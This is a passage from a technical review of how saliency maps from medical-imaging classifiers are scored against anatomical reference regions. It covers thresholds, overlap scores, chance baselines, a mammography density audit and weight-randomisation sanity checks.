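The choice of reference also determines which regions count as correct. In the meta-analysis that Leonardsen and colleagues used, the strongest regions were the nucleus accumbens (a small structure deep in the front of the brain), the amygdala and the parahippocampal gyrus, and the network's map matched. A researcher with an atlas outline of the hippocampus alone would have counted all three as misses. Studies in this type of meta-analysis usually measure grey matter, so their combined map contains little information about the fluid-filled ventricles. Lepcha and colleagues found more saliency relative to size in the ventricles than in the hippocampus, and a map like theirs would get little credit for that when compared with a grey-matter reference.

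### Hippocampal saliency and hippocampal volume in individuals

A saliency map can match the average patient without reflecting differences between patients. Dyrba and colleagues tested whether maps reflect these differences in *Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps*. They reasoned that if a network detects shrinkage of the hippocampus, maps for people with a smaller hippocampus should show more relevance there.

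They trained a network on grey-matter maps from 663 people, treating Alzheimer's dementia and mild cognitive impairment as one class. They first adjusted every voxel for age, sex, head size and scanner magnet strength. In a separate German sample of 474 people, they added up the relevance inside the atlas outline of the hippocampus and compared it with hippocampal volume. The correlation was −0.87, so smaller hippocampi tended to have more relevance. For ten more networks, each trained on about nine-tenths of the same data, the median correlation was −0.84, but the weakest was −0.44.

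These correlations are high, but the −0.87 for hippocampal relevance should be compared with −0.62, the correlation between hippocampal volume and whole-brain relevance, rather than with zero. In relevance propagation, the total relevance comes from the classifier's score, so a person with a higher disease score has more of it. If a network always put 5% of the relevance in the hippocampus, whatever the condition of the hippocampus, hippocampal relevance would still have a correlation of −0.62 with volume. Relevance in other regions also had weaker correlations with hippocampal volume, which supports the researchers' view that the result was specific to the hippocampus.

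Dyrba and colleagues calculated hippocampal volume from the same grey-matter maps that the network received, with the same outline and adjustments, so the volume was essentially the sum of the network's inputs in that region. The rule for relevance propagation also uses the value of each input, so relevance and volume were related even before the network was trained. A volume traced by hand on the original scan would have been a more independent check.

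Hippocampal volume alone also classified people nearly as well as the network did. In the German sample, the AUC for distinguishing people with Alzheimer's dementia from healthy people was 0.943 for volume and 0.953 for the network. Almost any accurate classifier will therefore give higher scores to people with small hippocampi, even if it uses the ventricles or another structure that changes at the same time. Correlating volume with the hippocampus's share of each person's relevance would remove the effect of the total score, but it would not show whether the network relied on the hippocampus. Testing that requires changing the image.

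### Schizophrenia, where the anatomy is unsettled

Researchers can at least agree that a saliency map for Alzheimer's disease should mark the medial temporal lobe, but they have no such region for schizophrenia. In *Decision processes in 3D structural MRI schizophrenia classification evaluated with saliency maps*, Jelitzki, Reichenbach and Windberger (2026) describe schizophrenia's effects on the brain as subtle, distributed and still under investigation, and conclude that a ground truth isn't possible.

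Researchers trained seven network architectures on scans from 101 patients and 91 healthy people. Average accuracy was above 70% for all seven, with no significant difference between them, and their AUCs ranged from 0.75 to 0.85. The researchers expected networks that had learned the real effects of the disorder to converge on similar anatomy, but most of the Grad-CAM maps differed greatly.

Without an agreed region, they chose among the networks with three looser checks:

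- At least half of the saliency should lie within the brain, with more leniency for healthy people. Four of the seven networks failed.
- The saliency's centre of mass (its average position, weighted by strength) should vary little from person to person. The other three networks passed.
- The centre of mass should differ between patients and healthy people. One of the three failed, which left networks called BrainID and ResNet18.

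The first check uses the whole brain as the reference region, to avoid favouring regions named in earlier studies. It can expose a bad map, but a pass provides almost no information about schizophrenia, since the map from a classifier that recognised people's sex could pass just as easily. The failures are more informative. Software had already removed the skull, leaving the space outside the brain blank. Saliency there might have spread from the edge of the brain, the same feature that misled the classifiers of Tinauer and colleagues, although the reference region included a margin to allow for blur.

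The third check creates a problem for the next stage of the study, in which the researchers looked for voxels where saliency differed between patients and healthy people. They had already discarded a network because its maps didn't differ enough between the groups, so the remaining networks were more likely to show a difference. Saliency could also differ in a region where the tissue was identical in both groups. Each network had a single output, so a patient's map showed evidence for schizophrenia and a healthy person's map showed evidence against it.

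Both networks had one large cluster of significant voxels. The researchers took the top 1% of voxels in each cluster and found no overlap between the networks. They then intersected the two full clusters and took the top 1% of what remained. Two regions, the right superior frontal gyrus and the triangular part of the right inferior frontal gyrus, appeared in both networks' results and in the intersection.

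These are the study's most stable findings, but "stable" here means that both networks marked some part of the same atlas region. A single voxel from the top 1% could link a region to a network, although the researchers then dropped regions below a 2% cut-off. Large regions are more likely to contain such a voxel. Both networks also learned from the same 192 people, so they may have learned the same peculiarity of the dataset.

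Jelitzki and colleagues argue that the results are plausible because reviews of schizophrenia most often name frontal, temporal and subcortical regions. Both networks emphasised frontal regions. BrainID also marked temporal regions, while ResNet18 marked the putamen, which is subcortical, and the insula, which other studies have linked to the disorder. An earlier analysis of the same dataset also found less grey matter in the frontal and temporal lobes and the insula. The two networks differed on most specific regions, but both sets of results could be matched to published findings.

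### From known regions to new ones

Researchers often hope to use a match to support new discoveries, reasoning that a map that recovers the expected regions can probably be trusted about unexpected ones. Dyrba and colleagues, for example, suggest that their approach might reveal features for telling different dementias apart, where clear clinical criteria are still missing. Jelitzki and colleagues treat agreement with earlier studies as support for a method they propose for finding new markers of psychiatric disorders.

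People calibrate instruments this way. A thermometer that reads correctly at the freezing and boiling points of water is probably also correct at 50 °C. This inference depends on assumptions that are reasonable for thermometers but doubtful for saliency maps.

One possible explanation for a match between the map and the known regions is that the map reflects what the classifier uses. But a network with random weights still had a correlation of 0.40, so some agreement can occur for other reasons.

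The saliency method must also work as well in the new region as in the known ones. Its errors can vary across the brain, so success with one kind of tissue is weak evidence that it will work on another. Input-times-gradient maps are faint wherever the image is dark, and a class activation map may separate two large lobes but merge the hippocampus with the ventricle beside it.

Even if both assumptions hold, a new region on the map is evidence of disease there only if the classifier uses that region because of the disease. A network can use healthy tissue as a suppressor variable. It can also rely on both real shrinkage in the hippocampus and a scanner artefact in the frontal lobe. A faithful map would then mark both regions, and the match in the hippocampus would be no reason to think the frontal lobe was diseased.

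Finally, the match must be unlikely to occur by chance. Long lists of "known" regions are most harmful here because they make chance matches likely. Suppose earlier papers have linked a disease to regions that make up 60% of the brain, and a worthless map marks five regions at random. There is a 99% chance that at least one of the five is on the list, and a 68% chance that at least three are. If the list covers only 10% of the brain, the chance of three or more matches falls to 0.9%.

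The effect on how much to trust the map is large. Imagine a researcher who initially thinks that a map is equally likely to be sound or random. Suppose a sound map would place at least three of its five regions on the long list 95% of the time. Seeing that result should raise the researcher's confidence only from 50% to 58%. Suppose a sound map would manage the same on the short list just 60% of the time, because the list leaves out some truly affected regions. Success should now raise confidence to 99%, even though a sound map would often fail. (This calculation rules out only random maps. A map that follows the general shape of the brain could match a short list for the wrong reason.)

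A researcher can also add regions to the list after seeing the map. A search for "schizophrenia" and the name of almost any large brain region will find a paper that links them. If the researcher searches only for the regions that the map marked, every hit looks like confirmation. The researcher can then present any region the search fails to explain as a discovery, so no result can count against the map.

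Fixing the list in advance would solve much of this problem. Before producing any maps, the researcher would write down the expected regions, the side of the brain, the threshold and the number of matches that would count as success. The list should also include regions that the map should not highlight, because otherwise a map that highlights everything would pass. A short list is easy to defend for Alzheimer's disease, but for schizophrenia researchers would have to choose among the many regions reported in the literature, and trying to do so might show that the field isn't ready for this kind of test.

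Even a successful match would not prove the new region's importance. Martin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Neuroimaging-Based Dementia Diagnosis*, acknowledge that new findings are difficult to confirm because saliency methods vary widely and there is no consensus on which is most reliable. They applied 11 methods to two kinds of network and propose that similar maps across methods and models strengthen the case for a region. Such agreement helps rule out a fault in one method or network. However, the methods with the most similar maps were all based on gradients, so they could share an error, and networks trained on the same scans can learn the same shortcut.

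A separate measurement of the region's volume, metabolism or tissue is better evidence, preferably in people whose scans were not used to choose the region. The researcher should make the same measurement in regions that the map did not highlight, because if a disease shrinks the whole brain, any region would appear to confirm the map.

Ahmadi and colleagues come close to this approach in their study of Lewy bodies. Their network learned to predict age, rather than classify disease, from the scans of healthy people. They applied it to 803 people with cognitive impairment, grouped by tests for Alzheimer's and Lewy body disease. On average, the predicted age exceeded actual age by 6.6 years in people with signs of both diseases and by 4.3 years in those with signs of Alzheimer's alone.

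The researchers compared the groups' saliency maps to see which regions might account for the difference. They describe the maps as a way to generate hypotheses and say that high saliency is not evidence of tissue loss. They used the maps and earlier literature to choose regions, then measured the volumes of those regions with separate software and based their claims about shrinkage on the measurements. In people with both diseases, the medial temporal lobe lost 0.12 cm³ more per year than in people with Alzheimer's alone, and the occipital lobe lost 0.20 cm³ more.

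The volumes came from the same group of patients as the maps, and the main analysis had no comparison region chosen for its low saliency. All four areas it tracked shrank faster in people with both diseases, so the results can't show whether the maps had identified especially vulnerable tissue or most of the brain was shrinking faster. The areas where the maps differed most between the two groups also included the basal forebrain, a source of the chemical messenger acetylcholine. Earlier work had linked this area to Lewy bodies, but Ahmadi and colleagues didn't measure its volume, so its role in their patients remains a hypothesis.

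## Turning the top of the map into a score and comparing it with chance

To compare a saliency map with a reference region, researchers reduce the map's values, often millions of them, to a single score. Most studies keep only the top percentile of saliency values and measure how much of that area lies inside the reference region. The score depends on several processing choices, and it means little without knowing what an uninformative map would score.

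### From a map to a marked region

If a map has both positive and negative values, the researcher needs a rule for handling the sign. *On the design of convolutional neural networks* (2019), a study of Alzheimer's disease, used the magnitude of the gradient, whereas Jaheen scored only the positive part of each map. If the researcher also smooths the map, the result depends on whether smoothing comes before or after this step. Suppose two neighbouring voxels have the values 1 and −1. Their average is 0, but the average of their magnitudes is 1. A region full of such pairs would therefore be blank if the map is smoothed first and bright if the magnitudes are taken first. Smoothing also spreads saliency across anatomical borders, as a coarse grid does.

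The next choice is whether to take the top percentage from the whole image or only from the organ. At 1 mm resolution, a brain fills roughly 1.4 million of the 9.8 million voxels in a 160 × 240 × 256 scan. The top 5% of the whole image is about 490,000 voxels, enough to cover a third of the brain, while the top 5% of the brain is only 70,000. Restricting the map to the brain makes the percentage easier to interpret, but it also hides any saliency outside the brain, which might have shown that the classifier relies on a shortcut. It therefore helps to record the share of saliency outside the brain before discarding it.

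Many studies average the maps of a group before applying a threshold. In *Understanding Graph Isomorphism Network for rs-fMRI Functional Connectivity Analysis* (2020), a network predicted people's sex from brain activity in 400 regions. The researchers averaged the maps, rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1 and kept the top 5%, or 20 regions. They then repeated the procedure with about a tenth of the people at a time and counted how many of the 20 regions reappeared. (Two random sets of 20 would share one region on average.)

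Averaging maps across people reduces noise, but the average may not resemble any one person's map. If half the patients have saliency only in the temporal lobe and half only in the frontal lobe, the average map shows both lobes at half strength. Maps with unusually large values also dominate the average unless the researcher rescales each map first. Alternatively, the researcher can apply the threshold to each person's map and count how many people have each voxel in their top 5%.

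The threshold itself can follow several rules, which behave differently when the map contains only faint noise.

| Rule | What it marks | Result on faint noise |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% | A fixed share of the voxels | Marks the same share as on any other map |
| Half the maximum | Voxels at least half as bright as the brightest | Marks the peaks of the noise |
| Otsu's method | The brighter of two groups, split so that values within each group vary as little as possible | Still splits the values into two groups |
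| Mean plus two standard deviations | Unusually bright voxels | Marks about 2% if the noise follows a normal distribution |
| Fixed value | Voxels above a level set in advance | Marks nothing if the noise stays below that level |

A percentile threshold normally marks the same share of voxels on every map. The top 5% of 100,000 brain voxels is 5,000 voxels, whether the map belongs to a patient with a predicted disease probability of 0.99 or a healthy person with a probability of 0.01. If every voxel is zero, however, the 95th percentile is also zero, so a program that keeps values equal to the threshold marks the whole brain, and one that keeps only higher values marks nothing. This problem can occur with Grad-CAM maps because they contain many zeros.

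Setting the threshold at a fraction of the map's maximum has a different weakness, because one stray voxel can determine the threshold for the whole map. *Generalizable deep learning model for early Alzheimer’s disease detection from structural MRIs* (Liu, Masurkar and colleagues, 2022) used a fixed threshold of 0.001, the size of the gradient in background areas without brain tissue. With a fixed threshold, a faint map can correctly come out empty. However, the study used the gradient of the probability, so the threshold will tend to mark fewer voxels in the people whom the network classifies most confidently.

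The choice of threshold can change the conclusion. *3D Grid-Attention Networks for Interpretable Age and Alzheimer's Disease Prediction* (2020) compared maps for predicting a person's age with maps for recognising Alzheimer's disease. In healthy people, lowering the threshold from two standard deviations above the mean to half a standard deviation above it raised the overlap between the two tasks from 0.39 to 0.52 for one set of attention maps, but reduced it from 0.29 to 0.10 for another. The two sets therefore look similar only at the stricter threshold. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, found that changing the threshold could shift a score by more than most reported differences between methods.

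A researcher with no reason to prefer one threshold can choose it on one set of images and apply it to another. *Direct Automatic Coronary Calcium Scoring in Cardiac and Chest CT* (2019), which maps calcium deposits in the heart's arteries, takes the threshold that gave the best overlap on a validation set and uses it unchanged on the test sets. This avoids the inflated scores that come from tuning a map's threshold on the same reference used to score it, as *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns* does.

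### What the scores measure

An invented example shows how the common scores differ. A brain has 100,000 voxels, and the reference region has 2,000 of them, or 2%. The top 5% of the map is 5,000 voxels, and 400 of these lie in the region. If the 5,000 voxels were scattered at random, about 100 of them (2%) would land there.

| Score | Calculation | This map | Random scatter | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
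| Precision | 400 / 5,000 | 8% | 2% | 40% |
| Coverage | 400 / 2,000 | 20% | 5% | 100% |
| Dice | 2 × 400 / (5,000 + 2,000) | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| Intersection over union | 400 / (5,000 + 2,000 − 400) | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Enrichment | 8% / 2% | 4 | 1 | 20 |
| Any overlap | 1 if at least one voxel overlaps | 1 | almost always 1 | 1 |

A reader would probably call the map a failure from its Dice score of 0.11 alone, but a success from its enrichment of 4 alone. Dice is low partly because the marked region is two and a half times as large as the reference region. Even if the map marked the whole reference region, the other 3,000 marked voxels would limit the score to 0.57. This maximum would be 0.18 with a top 20% threshold and 1 with a top 2% threshold. Dice scores from studies with different thresholds or different regions are therefore not comparable unless the studies also report the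 maximum possible score.

Intersection over union ranks maps of one image in the same order as Dice and has the same problem. Qiu turned maps of chest radiographs into boxes and compared them with boxes that a radiologist had drawn. A predicted box ρ times as large as the radiologist's can't score above 1/ρ. The median box from a class activation map was 5.92 times as large, which limits its score to 0.17 even if it is perfectly placed. Some studies divide the overlap by the area of the predicted box alone, so a method can raise its score just by producing smaller boxes.

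In *TinyViT-Batten*, Uppalapati, Yimenicioglu and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer to recognise Batten disease, a rare inherited disease that destroys brain tissue in children. The top 20% of pixels in its Grad-CAM maps had an average Dice overlap of 0.64 with the ventricles and 0.58 with the cortex. The team concluded that the network gives more attention to diseased tissue than two other networks with lower scores, but the overlaps are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the chance level or the highest possible score. If the ventricles filled 10% of the image, a random map would score 0.13 and the best possible map 0.67, so 0.64 would be nearly perfect. If the ventricles filled 5%, no map could score more than 0.40.

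The two scores are also difficult to reconcile. The ventricles and the cortex don't overlap, so no part of the marked region can count toward both scores. For a single map to have both scores, the cortex could be at most about 1.8 times as large as the ventricles. This limit is approximate because the published scores are averages. In a healthy brain the cortex is many times larger than the ventricles, although Batten disease enlarges the ventricles and thins the cortex. Uppalapati and colleagues also reported that 71% of the saliency fell within the 10% of voxels with the most shrinkage. That result is easier to interpret because a uniform map would place 10% there, which makes the enrichment about sevenfold.

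Some scores need no threshold. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the map's total saliency that falls inside the reference region. A uniform map would score the region's share of the image area, which is the chance level. Relevance rank accuracy takes as many of the most salient pixels as the region contains and is the fraction of them that fall inside it, so a perfect map can score 1 whatever the region's size.

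Chang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL*, used both scores on cross-sectional scans of the eye, with the whole retina as the reference region. For one disease, their network had a relevance mass accuracy of 82% and a relevance rank accuracy of 72%. A mass accuracy of 82% would be unremarkable if the retina filled 80% of the image but impressive if it filled 20%. They acknowledge that saliency within the retina doesn't show that the map highlights the disease.

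The pointing game counts a hit if the map's brightest pixel lies in the reference region. It ignores the rest of the map, so two maps with the same peak get the same result even if one spreads over the whole organ. Like relevance mass accuracy, it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, as *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) points out.

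Jaheen used a score called energy lift, which compares the saliency per pixel inside a lesion with the saliency per pixel in the rest of the breast. If E is the lesion's share of the saliency and π is its share of the area, then

energy lift = log₂ [(E/π) / ((1 − E)/(1 − π))]

The score is in bits, and each additional bit means the ratio doubles. A uniform map scores 0 whatever the size of the lesion. In the invented example, with marked voxels counted as 1 and all others as 0, the ratio is (0.08/0.02)/(0.92/0.98) = 4.3, or 2.1 bits. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, Jaheen mixed a small amount of a uniform map into each saliency map, so a lesion with no saliency scores about −6.7 bits.

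*Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) uses the most lenient score, called the concordance score, on images of prostate tissue. The researchers trained one set of networks on ordinary stained slides and another on infrared images of the same tissue. They took the top 1% to 10% of each map from Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, and gave the map a score of 1 if that region touched any tumour pixel. The infrared networks scored lower, which the researchers took as a sign that they rely more often on areas without a tumour.

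In the invented example, 5,000 randomly scattered voxels would miss the region with a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁴. Real maps are smoother, so their marked voxels cluster, and a random map with similar clusters is more likely to miss. If the marked voxels formed ten compact cubes of 500 voxels each, and the region were also a cube, random placement would touch it about 60% of the time. The chance level therefore depends on how fragmented the map is. In the tissue study, the tumours were the same for both sets of networks, but if the infrared maps were more compact, they would have touched fewer tumours by chance.

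*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that drafts radiology reports, argues that Dice and intersection over union are unsuitable for attention maps because a model can attend to the right place without tracing the lesion's outline. It reports a hit rate instead. This more lenient score is reasonable for a coarse map, but the easier it is to score a hit, the more important it is to compare the hit rate with chance.

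### Ranking the regions of an atlas

Many brain studies rank every region of an atlas by its saliency rather than testing one region. Each way of ranking favours regions of a certain size. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions* reports that the sum of relevance in a region mostly reflected the region's size. The researchers therefore also divided the sum by the number of voxels, which is equivalent to ranking by enrichment. They also calculated each region's gain by dividing the patients' sum by the average sum in healthy people. The regions with the highest gain were in the temporal lobe and included the hippocampus and amygdala, but also two areas that process sound.

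They then varied how much the method counted evidence against the disease and checked whether the same ten regions stayed at the top. The ranking by sum changed least, the size-normalised ranking changed more, and the ranking by gain was unstable. The sum's stability is not a reason to prefer it, because the sum depends partly on region size, which stays the same whatever the map shows. Gain was probably unstable because some settings left almost no relevance in healthy people's maps, and dividing by a number close to zero can produce a huge result.

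Dividing by size creates the opposite bias. Suppose a map is pure noise, with independent voxel values of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average over a region of 100 voxels typically differs from zero by about 0.1, and the average over 10,000 voxels by about 0.01. The smallest regions will therefore fill both the top and the bottom of the ranking. Ranking by the maximum favours large regions again, because they have more voxels that could be extreme. The expected maximum is about 2.5 for 100 voxels and 3.9 for 10,000. A high percentile, such as the 95th, has much less of this bias but is still noisy in small regions.

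Liu and colleagues ranked regions by the share of their voxels above the fixed threshold and excluded several structures with fewer than 120 voxels. That is a sensible precaution against noise, but it removed the horns of the lateral ventricles beside the hippocampus, so the ranking can't show whether saliency in the hippocampus has spilled over from the ventricle. *AXIAL* (2024), a study of Alzheimer's disease, gives several measures for each region, including the volume of overlap, the mean intensity and the share of the region that the map covers. A reader can then see whether a region ranks highly only because of its size.

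### What counts as chance

Researchers often assume the chance level equals the region's share of the image, but processing the map and the reference can change that level. Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, measured chance directly. Their networks used ultrasound videos of the heart to estimate how much blood the left ventricle, the main pumping chamber, ejects with each beat. The maps had only 7 × 7 cells, and a cell counted as part of the chamber if more than 20% of it lay inside an expert's outline. This rule enlarges the chamber on the grid, so the outline's area would give the wrong chance level.

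Chance is the average score of random maps put through the same threshold and scoring as the real ones. It was 0.164 in adults and 0.124 in children, whose hearts filled less of the grid. A raw overlap of 0.5 would therefore be 3.0 times chance in adults and 4.0 times chance in children. Even the corrected score does not measure how much a network relies on the chamber. Two networks had similar scores, 3.55 and 4.20 times chance, but when Han and Kim altered the chamber in the videos, the networks' dependence on it differed threefold.

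A null map lacks the information that the researcher wants to test for. A random map is only one kind of null map, and the choice of null map determines what a high score can rule out.

| Null map | What it keeps | What a score above it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform map | The size of the reference region | Saliency is denser in the region than elsewhere |
| The real map, shifted or rotated | The map's smoothness and the size of its bright areas | The position of the bright areas matters |
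| Map of typical lesion locations | Where lesions usually occur | The map follows this patient's lesion |
| Image-only contrast map | Whatever stands out in the image | The map does more than mark conspicuous spots |

Qiu applied the idea of a shifted map to boxes on chest radiographs. The predicted box had to beat the best of three control boxes of the same size, placed at a nearby position, a random position and the centre of the image. CAM and Grad-CAM did so for only two to four of seven findings, and for two of eight on a second dataset. Three radiologists passed the test for four to seven findings, so it isn't impossibly strict.

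An eighth finding, an enlarged heart, was useless as a test because the heart is in nearly the same place on every radiograph. A control box therefore reached the required overlap in every case. Including this finding raised the class activation maps' average score from 0.42 to 0.49 but gave no evidence that the maps had located a disease.

Comparison with a map of typical lesion locations guards against the same problem more generally. Jaheen cites a study of coronary calcium in which such a map outscored trained classifiers. This comparison works only for abnormalities that vary in position. In registered brain scans, the hippocampus is in almost the same place in everyone, so a map of its typical location would nearly match the reference region and no classifier could beat it. A researcher could instead test whether a patient's map matches that patient's own pattern of shrinkage better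 than another patient's map does.

The usual formulas for statistical significance assume that voxels are independent, so they give meaningless p-values for saliency maps. In the invented example, the expected overlap is 100 voxels. If the 5,000 marked voxels were independent, the standard deviation would be about 10, so an overlap of 400 would be about 31 standard deviations above chance, with a p-value of practically zero.

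Now suppose that the map comes from a coarse grid, so its voxels are marked in blocks of 500. The brain has 200 blocks, the reference region fills exactly four of them, and the map marks ten. The expected overlap is still 100 voxels. But a random choice of ten blocks includes at least one of the four 19% of the time, and one shared block gives an overlap of 500 voxels. The p-value for an overlap of 400 or more is therefore 0.19. Smoothness leaves the average overlap unchanged but makes large overlaps by chance much more common.

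A shifted map preserves this smoothness. The researcher moves the map by a random distance 999 times, scores each copy and counts how many score at least as high as the original. If 37 of them do, the p-value is (37 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.038. Shifting pushes some voxels near the edge of the brain outside it, so the researcher needs a rule for replacing them. Otherwise the shifted copies will mark less tissue than the original and be too easy to beat.

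A claim about patients in general requires treating patients as the independent units. Voxels in one scan are related, so a hundred scans of a million voxels each don't provide a hundred million independent observations. Several images from one patient, or several lesions in one image, are also related. Qiu had 984 boxes on 880 radiographs, so Qiu repeated the significant comparisons by resampling whole radiographs rather than boxes. Jaheen resampled patients because most had more than one image.

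### An audit of mammography maps

Jaheen used several of these controls together to test whether saliency maps locate cancers as well in dense breasts as in others. Dense tissue can hide tumours because it looks white on a mammogram, as many tumours do. Jaheen scored 1,345 malignant views from 751 patients, each showing one breast from above or from the side. Dense breasts appeared in 632 of the views and non-dense breasts in 713. Jaheen trained three types of convolutional network to distinguish malignant from benign lesions, and every view was new to the network that classified it.

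In the pointing game, a map scored a hit if its peak lay within 5 mm of the lesion. This tolerance raises the chance level by enlarging the target, from 1.3% of the breast to about 3% if the median lesion were round. The Grad-CAM peak hit 44% of lesions in dense breasts and 58% in non-dense breasts, both far above chance. A random peak would have hit slightly more often in dense breasts, so chance can't explain the higher hit rate in non-dense breasts.

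However, the two groups contained different mixes of lesion types. Calcifications made up 58.7% of the malignant views in dense breasts and 31.8% in non-dense breasts. Calcifications also scored 1.81 bits lower than solid masses. Multiplying the 27-percentage-point difference by 1.81 gives about 0.5 bits, so lesion type alone could account for much of the gap in energy lift. Jaheen used a regression to adjust for lesion type, lesion size, breast size, and several other features of the image.

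| Method | Gap in energy lift, unadjusted | Adjusted | Gap in hits per 100 cancers, unadjusted | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −0.86 bits | −0.15 bits | −14.1 | −7.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.62 bits | +0.10 bits | −10.4 | −3.7 |
| Occlusion | −1.27 bits | −0.56 bits | −12.7 | −6.8 |

Negative numbers mean worse maps in dense breasts. After adjustment, only occlusion had a statistically significant gap in energy lift. None of the adjusted gaps in hits was significant after Jaheen corrected for the number of tests, although the gaps for Grad-CAM and occlusion were still sizeable.

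The significant result for occlusion depends on the doubtful assumption that lesion type and the other features affected all three methods equally. Under that assumption, the regression removed about 0.66 bits from every gap, which was more than the whole gap for Integrated Gradients but only about half of the gap for occlusion. A statistical test supported letting the effects differ between methods. When Jaheen let them differ, the gaps were −0.17, −0.19 and −0.24 bits, and none was significant.

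The occlusion gap also came mainly from one network, EfficientNet. Its occlusion maps put no positive saliency on the lesion 17 percentage points more often in dense breasts, and each view where this happened received the minimum score of about −6.7 bits. If the other views scored at least as well as a uniform map on average, these extra failures alone would lower the dense group's mean by more than 1 bit. A few complete misses can therefore look like a moderate decline across all patients, which is a reason to report the share of misses next to the average.

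Whether to adjust for lesion type depends on why the groups differ. If dense tissue hides masses, radiologists will find relatively more calcifications in dense breasts, and the difference in lesion type is partly an effect of density. Adjusting for it would then remove some of the effect that the study is meant to measure. Jaheen also tried adjusting only for features that density can't have caused, such as breast area and the type of view. The Grad-CAM gap was then −0.51 bits, between the unadjusted and fully adjusted figures. The unadjusted gap still describes the maps that patients with dense breasts would receive.

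Three controls helped separate the effect of the image from that of the classifier. One, the image-only control, subtracted a heavily blurred copy of the mammogram from a lightly blurred one, leaving small spots that stand out from their surroundings. Even without a classifier, this map scored 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, so the lesions there were less conspicuous. The unadjusted gaps for all three saliency methods were larger, by 0.42 bits for Grad-CAM, 0.18 for Integrated Gradients and 0.83 for occlusion. Only the excess for occlusion remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

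The gap disappeared when Jaheen replaced the networks' learned weights with random ones. This control covered Grad-CAM and, on one type of network, Integrated Gradients. Filling in the lesion with surrounding tissue lowered the malignancy score less in dense breasts, which suggests that the classifiers relied less on the lesions there. The classifiers were also less accurate in dense breasts, with an AUC of 0.755 compared with 0.820. Some of the worse scores may therefore come from maps that correctly show a classifier relying less on the cancer.

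## Checking that the map depends on the trained model

When Jaheen gave the mammogram classifiers random weights, the gap between dense and non-dense breasts disappeared, so the gap came from something the networks had learned. The same substitution can test a saliency method on any task. If a network with random weights produces much the same map as the trained network, the map's match with anatomy is not evidence that the trained network learned anything.

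### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests of this kind. The weight test starts with a trained network and its map of one image:

1. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and make a new map of the same image.
2. Do the same to the layer before it, and continue down to the first layer, making a new map at each step.
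3. Compare each new map with the original.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on everyday photographs, in 17 steps, and repeated the test on small networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing. A variant of the test randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

In the label test, the researcher trains the same architecture on the same images but with shuffled labels. The network can still classify more than 95% of its training images correctly by memorising them, but it does no better than chance on new images. The researcher then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If randomly assigning diagnoses to CT scans left a map unchanged, the map could not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

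Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation works like the gradient but discards negative values at every layer on the way back to the image. Its maps hardly changed when the weights became random. Guided Grad-CAM incorporates those maps, and its own maps hardly changed either. It had the second-highest overlap in Wang and colleagues' comparison with the Alzheimer's meta-analysis, but its maps from a network with random weights might have scored nearly as well.

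Integrated Gradients and input times gradient had mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible in their maps after several blocks of Inception had random weights, and the absolute values of the old and new maps still had similar rankings. With the signs included, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues attributed the resemblance to multiplying by the image, which remains visible in the product even if random numbers replace the gradient.

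Skull-stripped brain scans make this problem worse. If the brain fills 14% of the grid and every other voxel is zero, input times gradient is zero at the same 86% of voxels whatever the weights. Suppose brightness is uniform inside the brain and two networks have unrelated gradients. The rank correlation between the absolute values of their maps is 0.99, because both maps rank the brain above the background. The correlation drops to zero if the researcher keeps the signs or ranks only the brain voxels.

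Saliency maps from random convolutional networks also tend to highlight edges. The networks' units usually output zero when their input is negative, so each unit is either on or off. In a flat part of the image, neighbouring units share the same on-off pattern, so the gradient stays constant. The pattern changes at an edge, and the gradient changes with it. Adebayo and colleagues derived this for a network with one layer and suspected that something similar happens in deeper ones. They also showed that an edge detector, which involves no classifier, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

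### What passing and failing show

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a sound method can fail the weight test because of the task. A picture of a digit contains only the digit, so an untrained network responds to its strokes, and a correct map of the trained network marks the strokes too.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which only part of the image's content matters. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from a particular group, here the espresso. The network was about 77% accurate. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the test on ordinary photographs, marked both photographs when the network was untrained but only the espresso after training. The plain gradient did the same. They compared example maps by eye, so they showed that guided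 backpropagation can depend on training but not how strongly.

Registered brain scans are more like the digits than the paired photographs. The brain always sits in the middle of an empty background, and the ventricles contrast sharply with the tissue around them. A network that relies on the ventricles could therefore have much the same map as an untrained one. The map would then provide no evidence that the network had learned anything, although the similarity would not prove the method faulty.

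Passing the test can also be weak evidence that a map depends on the trained model. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that pure noise gets an excellent score. Structural similarity, a common measure for comparing maps, depends on how two maps vary together within each small patch, and unrelated noise maps don't vary together. A program that ignored the classifier and returned new random numbers each time would therefore appear highly sensitive to the weights. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, so noise may account for part of their good results.

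Randomising from the top also leaves much of the network unchanged. The lower layers still respond more strongly to some parts of the image than to others, and random weights above them don't remove this difference. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into one unit through random weights, and one group is ten times as active as the other. According to a formula that Binder and colleagues derive, when the more active group's contribution is positive, the less active group's contribution exceeds it only about 3% of the time.

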